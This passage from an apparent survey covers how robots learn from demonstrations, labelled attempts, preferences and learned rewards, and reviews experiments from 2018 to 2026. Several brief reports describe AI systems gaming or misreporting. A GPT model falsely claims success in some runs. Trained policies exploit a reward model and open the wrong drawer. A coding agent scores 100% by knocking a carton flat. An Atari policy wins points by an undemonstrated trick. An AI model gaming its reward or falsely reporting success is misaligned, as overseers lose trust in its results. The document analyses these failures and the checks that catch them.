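In a preference query, the person would compare two runs, such as one where the robot pushes the cup and one where it pushes the teapot. If the robot executes both cleanly, the person's answer identifies the task. When there are only two candidate tasks, one label on one clean run also identifies it.

Comparisons are more informative than success labels when the robot executes poorly. Suppose both runs fail, one heading for the cup and the other for the teapot. Labelling both as failures leaves the robot's belief at 50%, but a person who must choose the better run can still favour the one that headed for the right object. With β = 1 and the same reward gap as between paths A and B, they do so 73% of the time, so their answer moves the robot's belief to 73%.

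Labels have an advantage when both runs are unacceptable. If the cup tips over in both and the person minds, two failure labels show that neither was good enough, whereas a comparison still ranks one above the other. A label also requires only one run instead of two, and the robot can use it to decide when to stop practising.

### Reaching with reversed joints

In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated robot arm with two joints has to reach one of two objects, and the demonstration shows which. For each task, each joint has an even chance of turning in the opposite direction, and the demonstrator's joints may not match the robot's. The demonstration therefore identifies the target but not which of four joint configurations the robot has.

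One attempt can reveal the configuration without a person judging it, because the robot can observe which way each joint turns in response to a command. After training on 10,000 such tasks, the second policy quickly learned to imitate the demonstrator on new ones, while methods that made no attempt struggled. The attempt was useful for what it revealed about the joints, so it did not have to be a good one. A first policy with some randomness in its actions scored lower on its own attempts but made the second policy easier to train.

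### Results with a simulated gripper

The main experiment used a simulated gripper that floated freely above a table, and four families of tasks: pressing buttons, grasping, pushing, and picking up an object and placing it at an edge. Each family had two types of task, as in the pushing example. A person used a virtual reality headset to record 1,536 demonstrations of 768 tasks involving 96 sets of kitchenware. Zhou and colleagues set aside 40 tasks with five sets of objects for the final test, and another 40 for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

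The table gives success rates on the test tasks for policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images. The last three rows show results for reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy and trained on each test task separately.

| Method | What it received for each test task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | 9% |
| Meta-imitation | One demonstration | 30% |
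| Watch, Try, Learn | One demonstration and one labelled attempt | 42% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,500 labelled attempts | 11% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 2,000 labelled attempts | 29% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 2,500 labelled attempts | 39% |

The cloned policy did badly because it had no information about which task to do. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because the meta-imitation policy had the same network design and training loss as π₁. The attempt and its label added 12 percentage points.

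Comparing one attempt with 2,500 overstates the advantage of Watch, Try, Learn. Reinforcement learning started without the demonstration, so it had to discover both the goal and the motion by trial and error. Watch, Try, Learn needed only one attempt on each new task because it had already trained on more than a thousand demonstrations and a large batch of attempts at other tasks. That earlier training is worthwhile for someone who wants a robot to learn many similar tasks, but it would save little effort for a single task.

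Zhou and colleagues also watched videos of the camera-based version and sorted its runs by outcome. In a "miss", the robot went for the correct object but failed to complete the task. The counts add up to 103, although the paper reports 100 tasks.

| Outcome of the first attempt | Number | Retry succeeded | Retry missed | Retry chose wrong object or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 29 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
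| Miss | 50 | 15 | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong object or place | 24 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The success rate rose from 28% on the first attempt to 42% on the retry, but the robot learned little from some of its failures. Of the 79 first attempts that went for the correct object, 50 missed. This puts e at 0.63, so a failure label without the video would raise a 50% belief that the robot had chosen the wrong object to only 61%.

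After attempts on the wrong object, 11 of 24 retries repeated the mistake, although these should have been the most useful failures because the robot could see what it had done and that it was wrong. After a miss, 12 of 50 retries switched to the wrong object or place, compared with 3 of 29 after a success. The numbers are small, but a policy that sometimes treats a miss as a wrong choice would be expected to produce this pattern. Zhou and colleagues identify misses on the first attempt as a common cause of failure, and suggest looking for strategies that produce more informative attempts than posterior sampling does.

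### Limits of the method

All of these results come from simulation, where a program assigned the labels. It counted a push as a success if the two objects touched and the correct one had moved further. A person would be slower and less consistent, and Jeon and colleagues' account of praise suggests that a person's labels might depend on what they expected of the robot. The test also used new objects but no new types of task, so it does not show whether the method could work out a type of goal that was absent from its training.

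The method produces a policy and no explicit reward function. What π₂ has inferred about the task exists only as numbers inside the network, so the only way to find out whether it has inferred that the target is the cup or the left-hand object is to watch what it does. A planner or a robot with a different arm could not reuse those numbers as it could a reward function.

### Later systems that learn from context

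Some later systems keep the same basic design, in which a fixed network receives demonstrations and attempts as input, but use much larger pretrained models. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy a memory of 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. As the robot watches and acts, a small part of the network updates its own weights to store a compressed history. In one test, the robot watched a video of a person assembling a toy electronic circuit and had to build the same one. The written instruction was identical for every circuit, so only the video showed which one to build. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with unfamiliar circuits, while a model with a different kind of memory failed every time.

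Jiang and colleagues also recorded runs in which a person took over whenever the robot made a mistake. During training, the policy received the whole run as input, mistakes included, but the loss covered only the person's corrections. On a toy-car assembly task, this improved the score by 36%. Training on the corrections alone improved it by an average of 13% across the two models with long memories. Like their loss, L₂ uses the robot's attempts as context and a person's actions as the target.

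Demonstrations alone can now achieve a higher success rate than the 30% in the gripper experiment. With *HOST* (2026), a robot learned new skills from a single human video in an average of 29 seconds and succeeded 62% of the time. The tasks differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but methods that add attempts now have a stronger baseline to beat.

General-purpose AI models can also learn from attempts without changing their weights. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot in 12 real tasks. It succeeded in 2 of 36 trials without a record of its earlier actions and their outcomes, in 19 with that record, and in 23 when the system also extracted lessons and kept them for later attempts. The choice of demonstration also mattered. After a flawless demonstration of towel folding, the model retried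 its fold and eventually gave up, but after one that showed a recovery from a mistake, it checked its grip and pulled the towel closer.

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in simulation. Showing the model one of its own successful episodes, rather than a person's, raised its average score on five tasks from 53.5% to 73%. On another task, the model failed all five attempts, then wrote itself instructions based on those failures and reached 60%. After revising the instructions, it succeeded in all five trials. Failed attempts were far more useful here than in the gripper experiment, perhaps because the model could identify what had gone wrong.

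The model still could not judge its own success reliably. Sharma and colleagues found that it falsely claimed success at the end of 12 of 50 runs without an example and 12 of 50 runs with one. The written instructions also depended on graded results from the simulator, so the model was not supplying its own labels.

### Later systems that practise at length

Other methods use the demonstration to get started and then update the policy over many labelled attempts. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The method makes 16 attempts from the same starting point and scores each one by its label (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the average label of the other 15. If 4 attempts succeed, each success scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each failure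 scores 0 − 4/15 = −0.27. The policy then shifts towards the actions in the attempts with positive scores. Each score therefore compares an attempt with the others in its group. If all 16 have the same label, every score is zero and the method discards the group, so the policy learns nothing until a group contains both a success and a failure.

Practice helped most when only the scene was new. In the best case, a policy that had learned the task in another scene and had one demonstration in the new one went from 3.5% to 97.2% success within 15 rounds of practice. At 160 attempts per round, that is roughly 2,400, about as many as reinforcement learning needed in the gripper experiment. When the scene stayed the same but the goal changed, for example from putting a mug on the right plate to putting it on the left one, practice raised average success from 0.7% to 59.7%, given three demonstrations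 of the new goal.

Results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, follow the same pattern. *π_RL* (2025) first trained a policy on about 20 demonstrations per task, then raised its success on ten long tasks from 43.9% to 94% using only success labels. In *Agentic-VLA* (2026), imitation alone from a single demonstration averaged 43.6% success, and practice raised this to 70.5%.

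A robot that rarely succeeds gets few useful labels, and *FAR* (2026) points out that rerunning the same policy after a failure often repeats the mistake. FAR therefore identifies the actions that led to the failure and updates the policy away from them before retrying. In *WISER-RL*, Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sample several possible actions from the policy at each decision, and if the actions differ too much, a GPT model takes over for the rest of the attempt. The policy imitates the successful attempts and learns from the failures through reinforcement learning. After a final period of practice without the GPT model, the policy succeeded in every evaluation on six LIBERO tasks and two real-world tasks, starting from one human demonstration of each.

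These success rates mostly measure how well a robot learns to carry out a task whose goal someone has already specified. An instruction names the task, and in simulation a program checks the result. For example, *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits one demonstration into segments, ties each segment to an object, and learns from success labels how to stretch and shift the segments when the objects move. It averaged 92.7% success on 15 simulated tasks after about 54,000 simulation steps. But a language model chooses the objects before practice begins, so in the pushing example, tying the motion to the cup would already settle that the cup matters, not its side of the table.

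*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers an explicit success criterion from the demonstration. It builds a simulated copy of the scene from the first camera frame and derives the criterion from the final state, as a list of geometric relations such as "the apple is in the bowl". It checks the copy by replaying the demonstration in it. An AI coding agent then practises in the copy, revising a control program after each round of failures. The programs succeeded on 97% of new layouts in simulation, compared with 8% for replaying the demonstration.

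Because the criterion does not depend on the robot's body, three other robots could practise in the same simulated scenes without demonstrations of their own. Across all four robots, the programs succeeded in 80% of 280 real trials. Watch, Try, Learn has no separate description of the goal that other robots could reuse.

The criterion covers only the end of the task, so in the cup example path B would satisfy it despite hitting the vase, unless the list of relations included the vase. Sun and colleagues have a person confirm each criterion once before practice. This check changed only one of the eight criteria, for a task in which a box had to end up upright. The check matters because the coding agent optimises whatever criterion it receives. Under a loosely worded criterion, a program that knocked a carton flat scored 100%.

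## Success labels on a robot's own attempts

In simulation, a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, but on a physical robot a person has to judge. Learning from camera images takes thousands of steps or more, too many for a person to judge one by one. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a neural network to do most of the judging and asked a person 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per task.

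### A classifier as the reward

Instead of giving demonstrations, the person supplies 80 images of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and a classifier learns to tell these from images of failure. Its output p(s) is the probability that image s shows a success, and the robot's reward is log p(s). A probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, 50% gives −0.7 and 99% gives almost 0. If the output changes gradually, the reward rises as the robot gets closer to the goal. To encourage gradual change, Singh and colleagues also train the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

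The quality of the reward depends on which failures the classifier was trained on. The simplest approach collects failures in advance, trains the classifier once and leaves it fixed. Suppose those failures all show the cup near its starting place. The classifier then has no basis for judging an image in which the gripper holds the cup up to the camera and hides the table, and it may rate it a likely success. A policy in training tries many actions and repeats those that score well, so it tends to find such errors even if they are rare. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier avoids this only if the failures in its training data cover the whole state space.

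*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which keeps collecting failures during training. It alternates between improving the policy and retraining the classifier, with the policy's latest attempts as negative examples. Once the robot starts holding the cup up to the camera, those images join the negatives and the classifier scores them lower. The classifier has the same form as in AIRL, but uses example success states instead of demonstrations.

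In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average with a fixed classifier, whose examples of failure came from random movement, and 0.64 metres away with VICE. VICE also beat training on the true success signal, which left the robot 1.61 metres away, probably because that signal is zero everywhere outside the goal region and so doesn't reward progress. But VICE needed many examples, using 500 success states for this task and 10,000 for one in which an arm pushed an object.

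### Asking about the likeliest successes

VICE labels every attempt a failure, including those that worked. With these labels, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and images from attempts rates a given kind of image at a / (a + b), where a is that kind's share of the success examples and b is its share of the images from attempts.

Suppose the task is to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, but every example shows a book in the left slot. The robot fills the left slot in 20% of its images and the right slot in another 20%. The classifier scores a book in the left slot at 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 and a book in the right slot at 0, the same as a book on the floor. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) addresses this by treating the attempts as a mixture of successes and failures, which its classifier learns to separate without anyone labelling them.

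In Singh and colleagues' method, the robot instead asks the person at fixed intervals. From the images collected since its last question, it picks the one with the highest predicted success and asks whether that image shows a success. If the person says yes, the robot adds the image to the examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the image is already among the negatives. If right-slot images come to make up 10% of the examples, their rating rises from 0 to 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.

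Singh and colleagues found that asking about the images the classifier is least sure of, a more common rule in active learning, worked poorly. The policy learns to reach states with high scores, so the harmful errors are failures rated as successes, and only questions about highly rated images can reveal them.

They tested the method on a Sawyer arm whose only input was a camera image. The table compares the method with each of its two parts alone and with a fixed classifier. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

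| Task | Questions | Training time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the fixed classifier's complete failure. VICE and the questions also seem to fix different errors. VICE adds thousands of negatives that nobody has to label, while the questions add successes that the original 80 images didn't cover.

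### Exploiting a fixed reward model

Many recent systems have returned to fixed rewards, using large pretrained models that score videos of any task. These models were trained on far more failures than a single-task classifier, but they still make errors that a policy can learn to exploit. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces one such model, reports that another, RoboReward, often gives its top score to a robot handling the wrong object.

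*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on such scores. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14%. Training on Robometer's scores raised successes by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised successes by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by 2. On a physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, versus 10% for those trained on the true signal.

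Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved little and scored far lower. An idealised form of the training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by a factor proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. With these averages and a scale of 2, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while fumbled attempts would become less common.

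The usual checks don't reveal this, because the success rate goes up and the reward model looks accurate. Robometer scored a success higher than a failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

A modest number of labels can reveal the problem before training. Luo and colleagues ran the initial policy 120 to 512 times, marked the wrong-object failures, and checked whether those failures scored higher than the attempts they could replace. This check predicted correctly in all nine of their training studies. They also trained a separate classifier on outcome labels from the simulator, and it scored wrong-drawer failures below average. A policy trained on this classifier succeeded more often and did not open the wrong drawer any more often.

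### From one label to a value for every action

A label on a final image doesn't show how quickly the robot got there or which earlier action caused a failure. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) label whole attempts and work backwards from the result. Their training method, RECAP, improves a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

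People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into a single success label. Every step of an attempt gets a reward of −1, except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to roughly minus the number of steps left. A second neural network, the value function V, learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the camera images and the instruction.

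The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions. The advantage of an action is

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 600 more steps. If it predicts 500 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If it instead predicts 900 because the robot has gripped the coffee holder at a bad angle, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 600 = −350. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) explains why this matters with the same example, in which a bad grasp causes the robot to get stuck only later, when it tries to insert the holder into the machine.

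RECAP attaches a tag to each action, positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold and negative if not. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the data, with the tag as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the tag is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

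Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, followed by demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task. In some attempts, a person watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, and the actions in these corrections always receive a positive tag. After each round of attempts, the researchers retrain the value function and the policy.

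### What demonstrations, attempts and corrections contributed

Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table shows the data collected on the robot and the change from a policy trained only on demonstrations.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50% |
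| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was around 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

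Only the first row isolates the contribution of labelled attempts. The T-shirt policy passed 90% success after one round, and the second round mainly made it faster. No person had shown it how to be faster. The incentive came from the −1 per step that the researchers had built into the reward, and the labels kept the robot from gaining speed by folding badly.

For the other tasks, Amin and colleagues do not report results without the corrections, so the gains can only be attributed to attempts and corrections together. They argue that corrections help with large mistakes and with finding solutions the robot would not try by itself, but do little for speed. An operator who takes over disrupts the attempt, and once the robot works about as fast as the operator, there is little left to correct. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a single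 round may not be enough.

Another test aimed to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which it often did. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is weaker evidence for the effect of labels alone than the other T-shirt result.

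Other groups have had mixed results with the same idea. On a humanoid robot, *ROVE* (2026) combined this kind of tagging with attempts and human interventions and improved over several rounds on two tasks. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found no gain on a simulated arm that moved a chess king between named squares. They added 10,000 labelled attempts to 10,000 demonstrations and tested each policy in 1,000 trials. Training with tags, whether from a value function or directly from the success label, did no better than training on the demonstrations alone for the same number of updates. The tag did have an effect, since changing it from positive to negative lowered success from 30% to 24% in one comparison.

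The chess study covers one task, with a single training run per setting. It left out RECAP's tagged pretraining and human corrections, although corrections from an automatic coach gave no consistent gain either. Still, it suggests that labelled attempts are not enough by themselves, and that some of RECAP's success may depend on a value function and policy already trained on many other tasks.

### Rewarding resemblance to earlier successes

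Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, get feedback for every step from success labels in a simpler way. They sort the robot's attempts into successes and failures and train a classifier to tell which group a state and action came from. The reward is

r(s, a) = success(s) + λ · log[w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)],

where success(s) is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The terms w⁺ and w⁻ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that contain this state and action at this point in the attempt, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If 30% of successes and 10% of failures pass through a state and action, the logarithm is log 3 = 1.1. With the shares reversed, it is −1.1. The method caps the logarithm so that it cannot grow without limit.

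Tsao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, adding a reward of this kind does not draw the robot away from the task, because any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises success. The proof relies on the fact that if the robot once succeeded after taking an action in some state, it can do so again. Successful policies can still score differently under the new reward. In the cup example, if the label ignores the vase and the robot's early successes all followed path B, the added term favours path B over path A, which the robot has never tried.

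In simulation, they fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on four tasks where it succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. With the new reward, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the success signal alone. On a physical arm, a person marked each success while the robot practised picking and placing, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the new reward, the robot's success rate passed 80% on all three tasks, whereas training on the success signal alone brought no improvement on two of them.

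The method is close to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with the robot's own successes in place of demonstrations. But it adds a successful attempt to the positive examples, whereas GAIL and VICE count it as a negative. To test how much this matters, Tsao and colleagues mixed successes into the failures, and the more they mixed in, the slower the robot learned. When a policy started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, though, GAIL did as well as the new method. Nearly every attempt at that stage is a failure, so calling them all failures mislabels few of them.

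### Success labels compared with preferences

A success label compares an attempt with a standard, while a preference compares it with another attempt. Labels also imply some preferences, since every success should rank above every failure. If k of n attempts succeed, the labels order k(n − k) pairs. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, 16 labels order 48 of the 120 possible pairs. Ranking all 16 attempts by comparison would take at least 45 answers, even from a person who never made a mistake. Labelling therefore takes little effort when the goal is clear, such as getting a mug to stand on a coaster.

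The formula gives zero when all the attempts fail, which is why Tan and colleagues discard such groups. If 19 of 20 attempts succeed, the labels order 19 of the 190 pairs, all involving the one failure. Labels are most useful in the middle of training, when the robot succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

When two attempts both fail, a comparison can still show which was better, as in the pushing example. The methods in this section instead rely on a network's estimate to rank failures. Singh's classifier gives a higher score to failures that look more like the example images, and the reward from Tsao and colleagues is higher for failures that share more steps with earlier successes. These estimates can be wrong, as the drawer experiment shows.

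Singh and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to choose between attempts early in training, when all of them may be equally bad. They also note that an earlier method based on comparisons needed about a thousand answers in simulation, while theirs needed at most 75 on a real robot. This difference somewhat overstates the advantage of success labels, because the tasks were different and the robot also started with 80 images of success.

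Late in training, most of what remains to be learned is style, such as avoiding the vase on the way to the spot. Comparisons can capture style that a label for successful delivery misses. The collar test addressed this by making the label stricter, but somebody first had to notice the fault and describe it, and a stricter standard leaves the robot with fewer successes to learn from. RECAP dealt with speed separately, by applying a fixed penalty to every step. This works because speed is easy to measure, but there is no equally simple measure of whether a movement looks careful or a shirt is neatly folded.

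## Rewards that let a robot outdo its demonstrator

RECAP's developers could write down that a faster run is better. When nobody can write down what would make a run better, the robot has to infer it, possibly from demonstrations that are all mediocre.

### Why matching a demonstrator limits performance

A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Most inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit because it assumes the demonstrations are close to optimal. Suppose a person with unsteady hands jerks the cup twice while carrying it to the spot. If a robot using maximum-entropy learning makes smoother attempts, the next update raises the reward for jerking.

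*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations of different quality. It looks for a reward that gives higher-ranked runs higher scores, and none of the runs has to be good. Suppose every run has some jerks, but the higher-ranked runs have fewer. A reward that falls with every jerk fits that ranking, and it also gives a run with no jerks a higher score than any run the person produced.

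The inferred reward doesn't have to be exact. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that the trained policy will beat the average demonstration if

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ).

The robot is guaranteed to outdo its demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by more than ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ). The return is a run's total reward under the person's true reward function, with later rewards discounted by γ. The largest error in the learned reward at any state is ε, and ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee covers a demonstrator who falls 5 short if ε_Φ is below 3. It doesn't cover one who falls only 1 short,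 though the robot may still do better.

### T-REX and ranked demonstrations

T-REX trains a neural network that assigns a reward to each state or image, and R(ξ) is the sum over a run. For each pair of runs it applies the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1:

loss = average of −log( exp(R(better)) / [exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse))] ).

The loss is low when the totals reproduce the ranking. Twelve ranked runs give only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts the runs into short clips and gives each clip the rank of its run. This produced 6,000 training pairs for most of the Atari games tested. Some of the labels are wrong, since a good run can contain a bad stretch. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. The robot makes no attempts until the reward is finished, then practises with reinforcement learning.

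The demonstrators in the main tests were partly trained game-playing programs, and their demonstrations were ranked by true score. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the trained policy's average score. It also includes D-REX, the method from the second 2019 paper, which used different demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
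|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 |

A high score doesn't always mean that the reward captured the demonstrator's aim. In Q*bert, the T-REX reward tracked the true score poorly, and the policy got its points from a repeatable trick, not shown in any demonstration, that lured an enemy off the edge of the board.

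Simulated walking robots trained with T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration for seven of eight demonstration sets, which covered three types of robot. Trained on the worst set for the HalfCheetah robot, the T-REX policy covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration and 199 for a policy trained on the true reward. The exception was a set for a four-legged robot, where the best demonstration covered 54.6 units and the T-REX policy covered 7.3. With demonstrations from novice human players, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing goals.

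Brown and colleagues also varied where the ranking came from. They showed pairs of runs to crowd workers, collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. These answers agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, the game with the least accurate answers, the policy scored almost nothing. Another test used runs from a program that was learning to walk. Without human rankings, T-REX ranked later runs above earlier ones, and it again beat the best demonstration for seven of the eight sets.

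### D-REX and ranking by noise

Watching a learner improve provides a ranking without anyone having to label the runs, but most demonstrators don't improve much while they demonstrate. D-REX instead generates worse versions of the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then runs that policy with a fraction of its actions replaced by random ones. Runs with less noise rank above runs with more, and T-REX learns a reward from that ranking. For the walking robots, one demonstration was enough to generate 100 ranked runs, five at each of 20 noise levels.

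Suppose D-REX clones the person with unsteady hands. With no noise, the clone jerks the cup 2 times, with 50% noise 5 times and with 100% noise 8 times. Let the reward be w times the number of jerks, and average the loss over the three pairs of runs:

| Weight on jerks | Rewards at 0%, 50% and 100% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8 | 4.03 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −2, −5, −8 | 0.03 |

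The loss is lower with the negative weight, which gives a run without jerks a score of 0, higher than the demonstrator's −2. Brown and colleagues describe the general principle that a feature is probably bad if it becomes more common with noise and probably good if it becomes rarer.

This principle can correct unsteadiness, but it can also reward a consistent fault. If the demonstrator always takes path B and knocks the vase, a noisy clone strays from the path, so it delivers the cup and hits the vase less often. Performance falls with noise, as D-REX assumes, but the highest-ranked runs have the most collisions, so the learned reward may favour collisions.

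D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs for each. The margins were 77% and 418% on two walking robots. However, some of the Atari gains did not require inferring anything about the demonstrator. An agent rewarded with 1 for every moment the game continued scored 5,584 points in Beam Rider and 69 in Breakout, both well above the best demonstration. The same reward failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its own method, which adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, owes part of its advantage over the demonstrator to tasks whose true reward happens to favour novelty.

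### Does more noise always mean worse performance?

Brown and colleagues support their assumption with a simple calculation. If the clone picks the best action with probability b, and noise replaces a fraction ε of its actions, then a run of T steps contains about T(1 − b(1 − ε)) wrong actions. With b = 0.8 and T = 100, that gives 20 wrong actions with no noise, 60 with 50% noise and 100 with 100% noise. The calculation assumes that each state has one right action among many and that a mistake doesn't affect later states. It also counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are.

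In the nine tasks used to test D-REX, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. But in most Atari games a clone with no noise could get stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in Breakout, so a little noise was better than none. D-REX also needed extra runs in which the player did nothing, and these were ranked last. Without them, the policy sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. The method therefore used some human judgement about what counts as bad.

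In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks and measured how performance declined. It followed an S-shaped curve, with the steep part at different noise levels in different tasks. So D-REX usually ranks the runs correctly, but its loss ignores the spacing between them. For three runs with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is smallest when the gaps r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₃ are equal. The middle run's reward therefore ends up halfway between the other two, whether its noise level was 50% or 1%. The proof assumes the three rewards can vary independently, but a real network also has to fit many other runs that share the same states.

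Their repair, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates the curve first. It trains AIRL on the demonstrations, adds noise to the resulting policy and scores the noisy runs with AIRL's reward. It then fits an S-curve,

S(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four letters are constants to fit. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total matches S(η), by minimising the squared difference. AIRL's reward can be unreliable for behaviour unlike its current policy's, so a variant called Noisy-AIRL adds noise to the policy during AIRL's own training.

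The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards on three simulated robots. It separates the effect of the new loss from the effect of the new data.

| Robot | D-REX with cloned runs | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR with cloned runs | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

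On Hopper, almost all of the improvement came from better runs, while on Ant the improvement required both changes. Policies trained with SSRR earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average reward, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

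A physical robot arm also learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five hand-guided demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% when trained with AIRL.

The S-curve still treats equal amounts of noise as equally harmful. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a vital moment, and that random actions cover only some of the ways to do a task badly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Imitating the Imperfect* that a robot can also learn from differences between people. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, so a classifier trained to predict who produced each action can separate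 the two kinds. This doesn't identify which kind is good, so an expert has to answer at least one question. The approach aims to recover the best behaviour in the data, whereas T-REX and D-REX aim to surpass it.

### When the controls hold the demonstrator back

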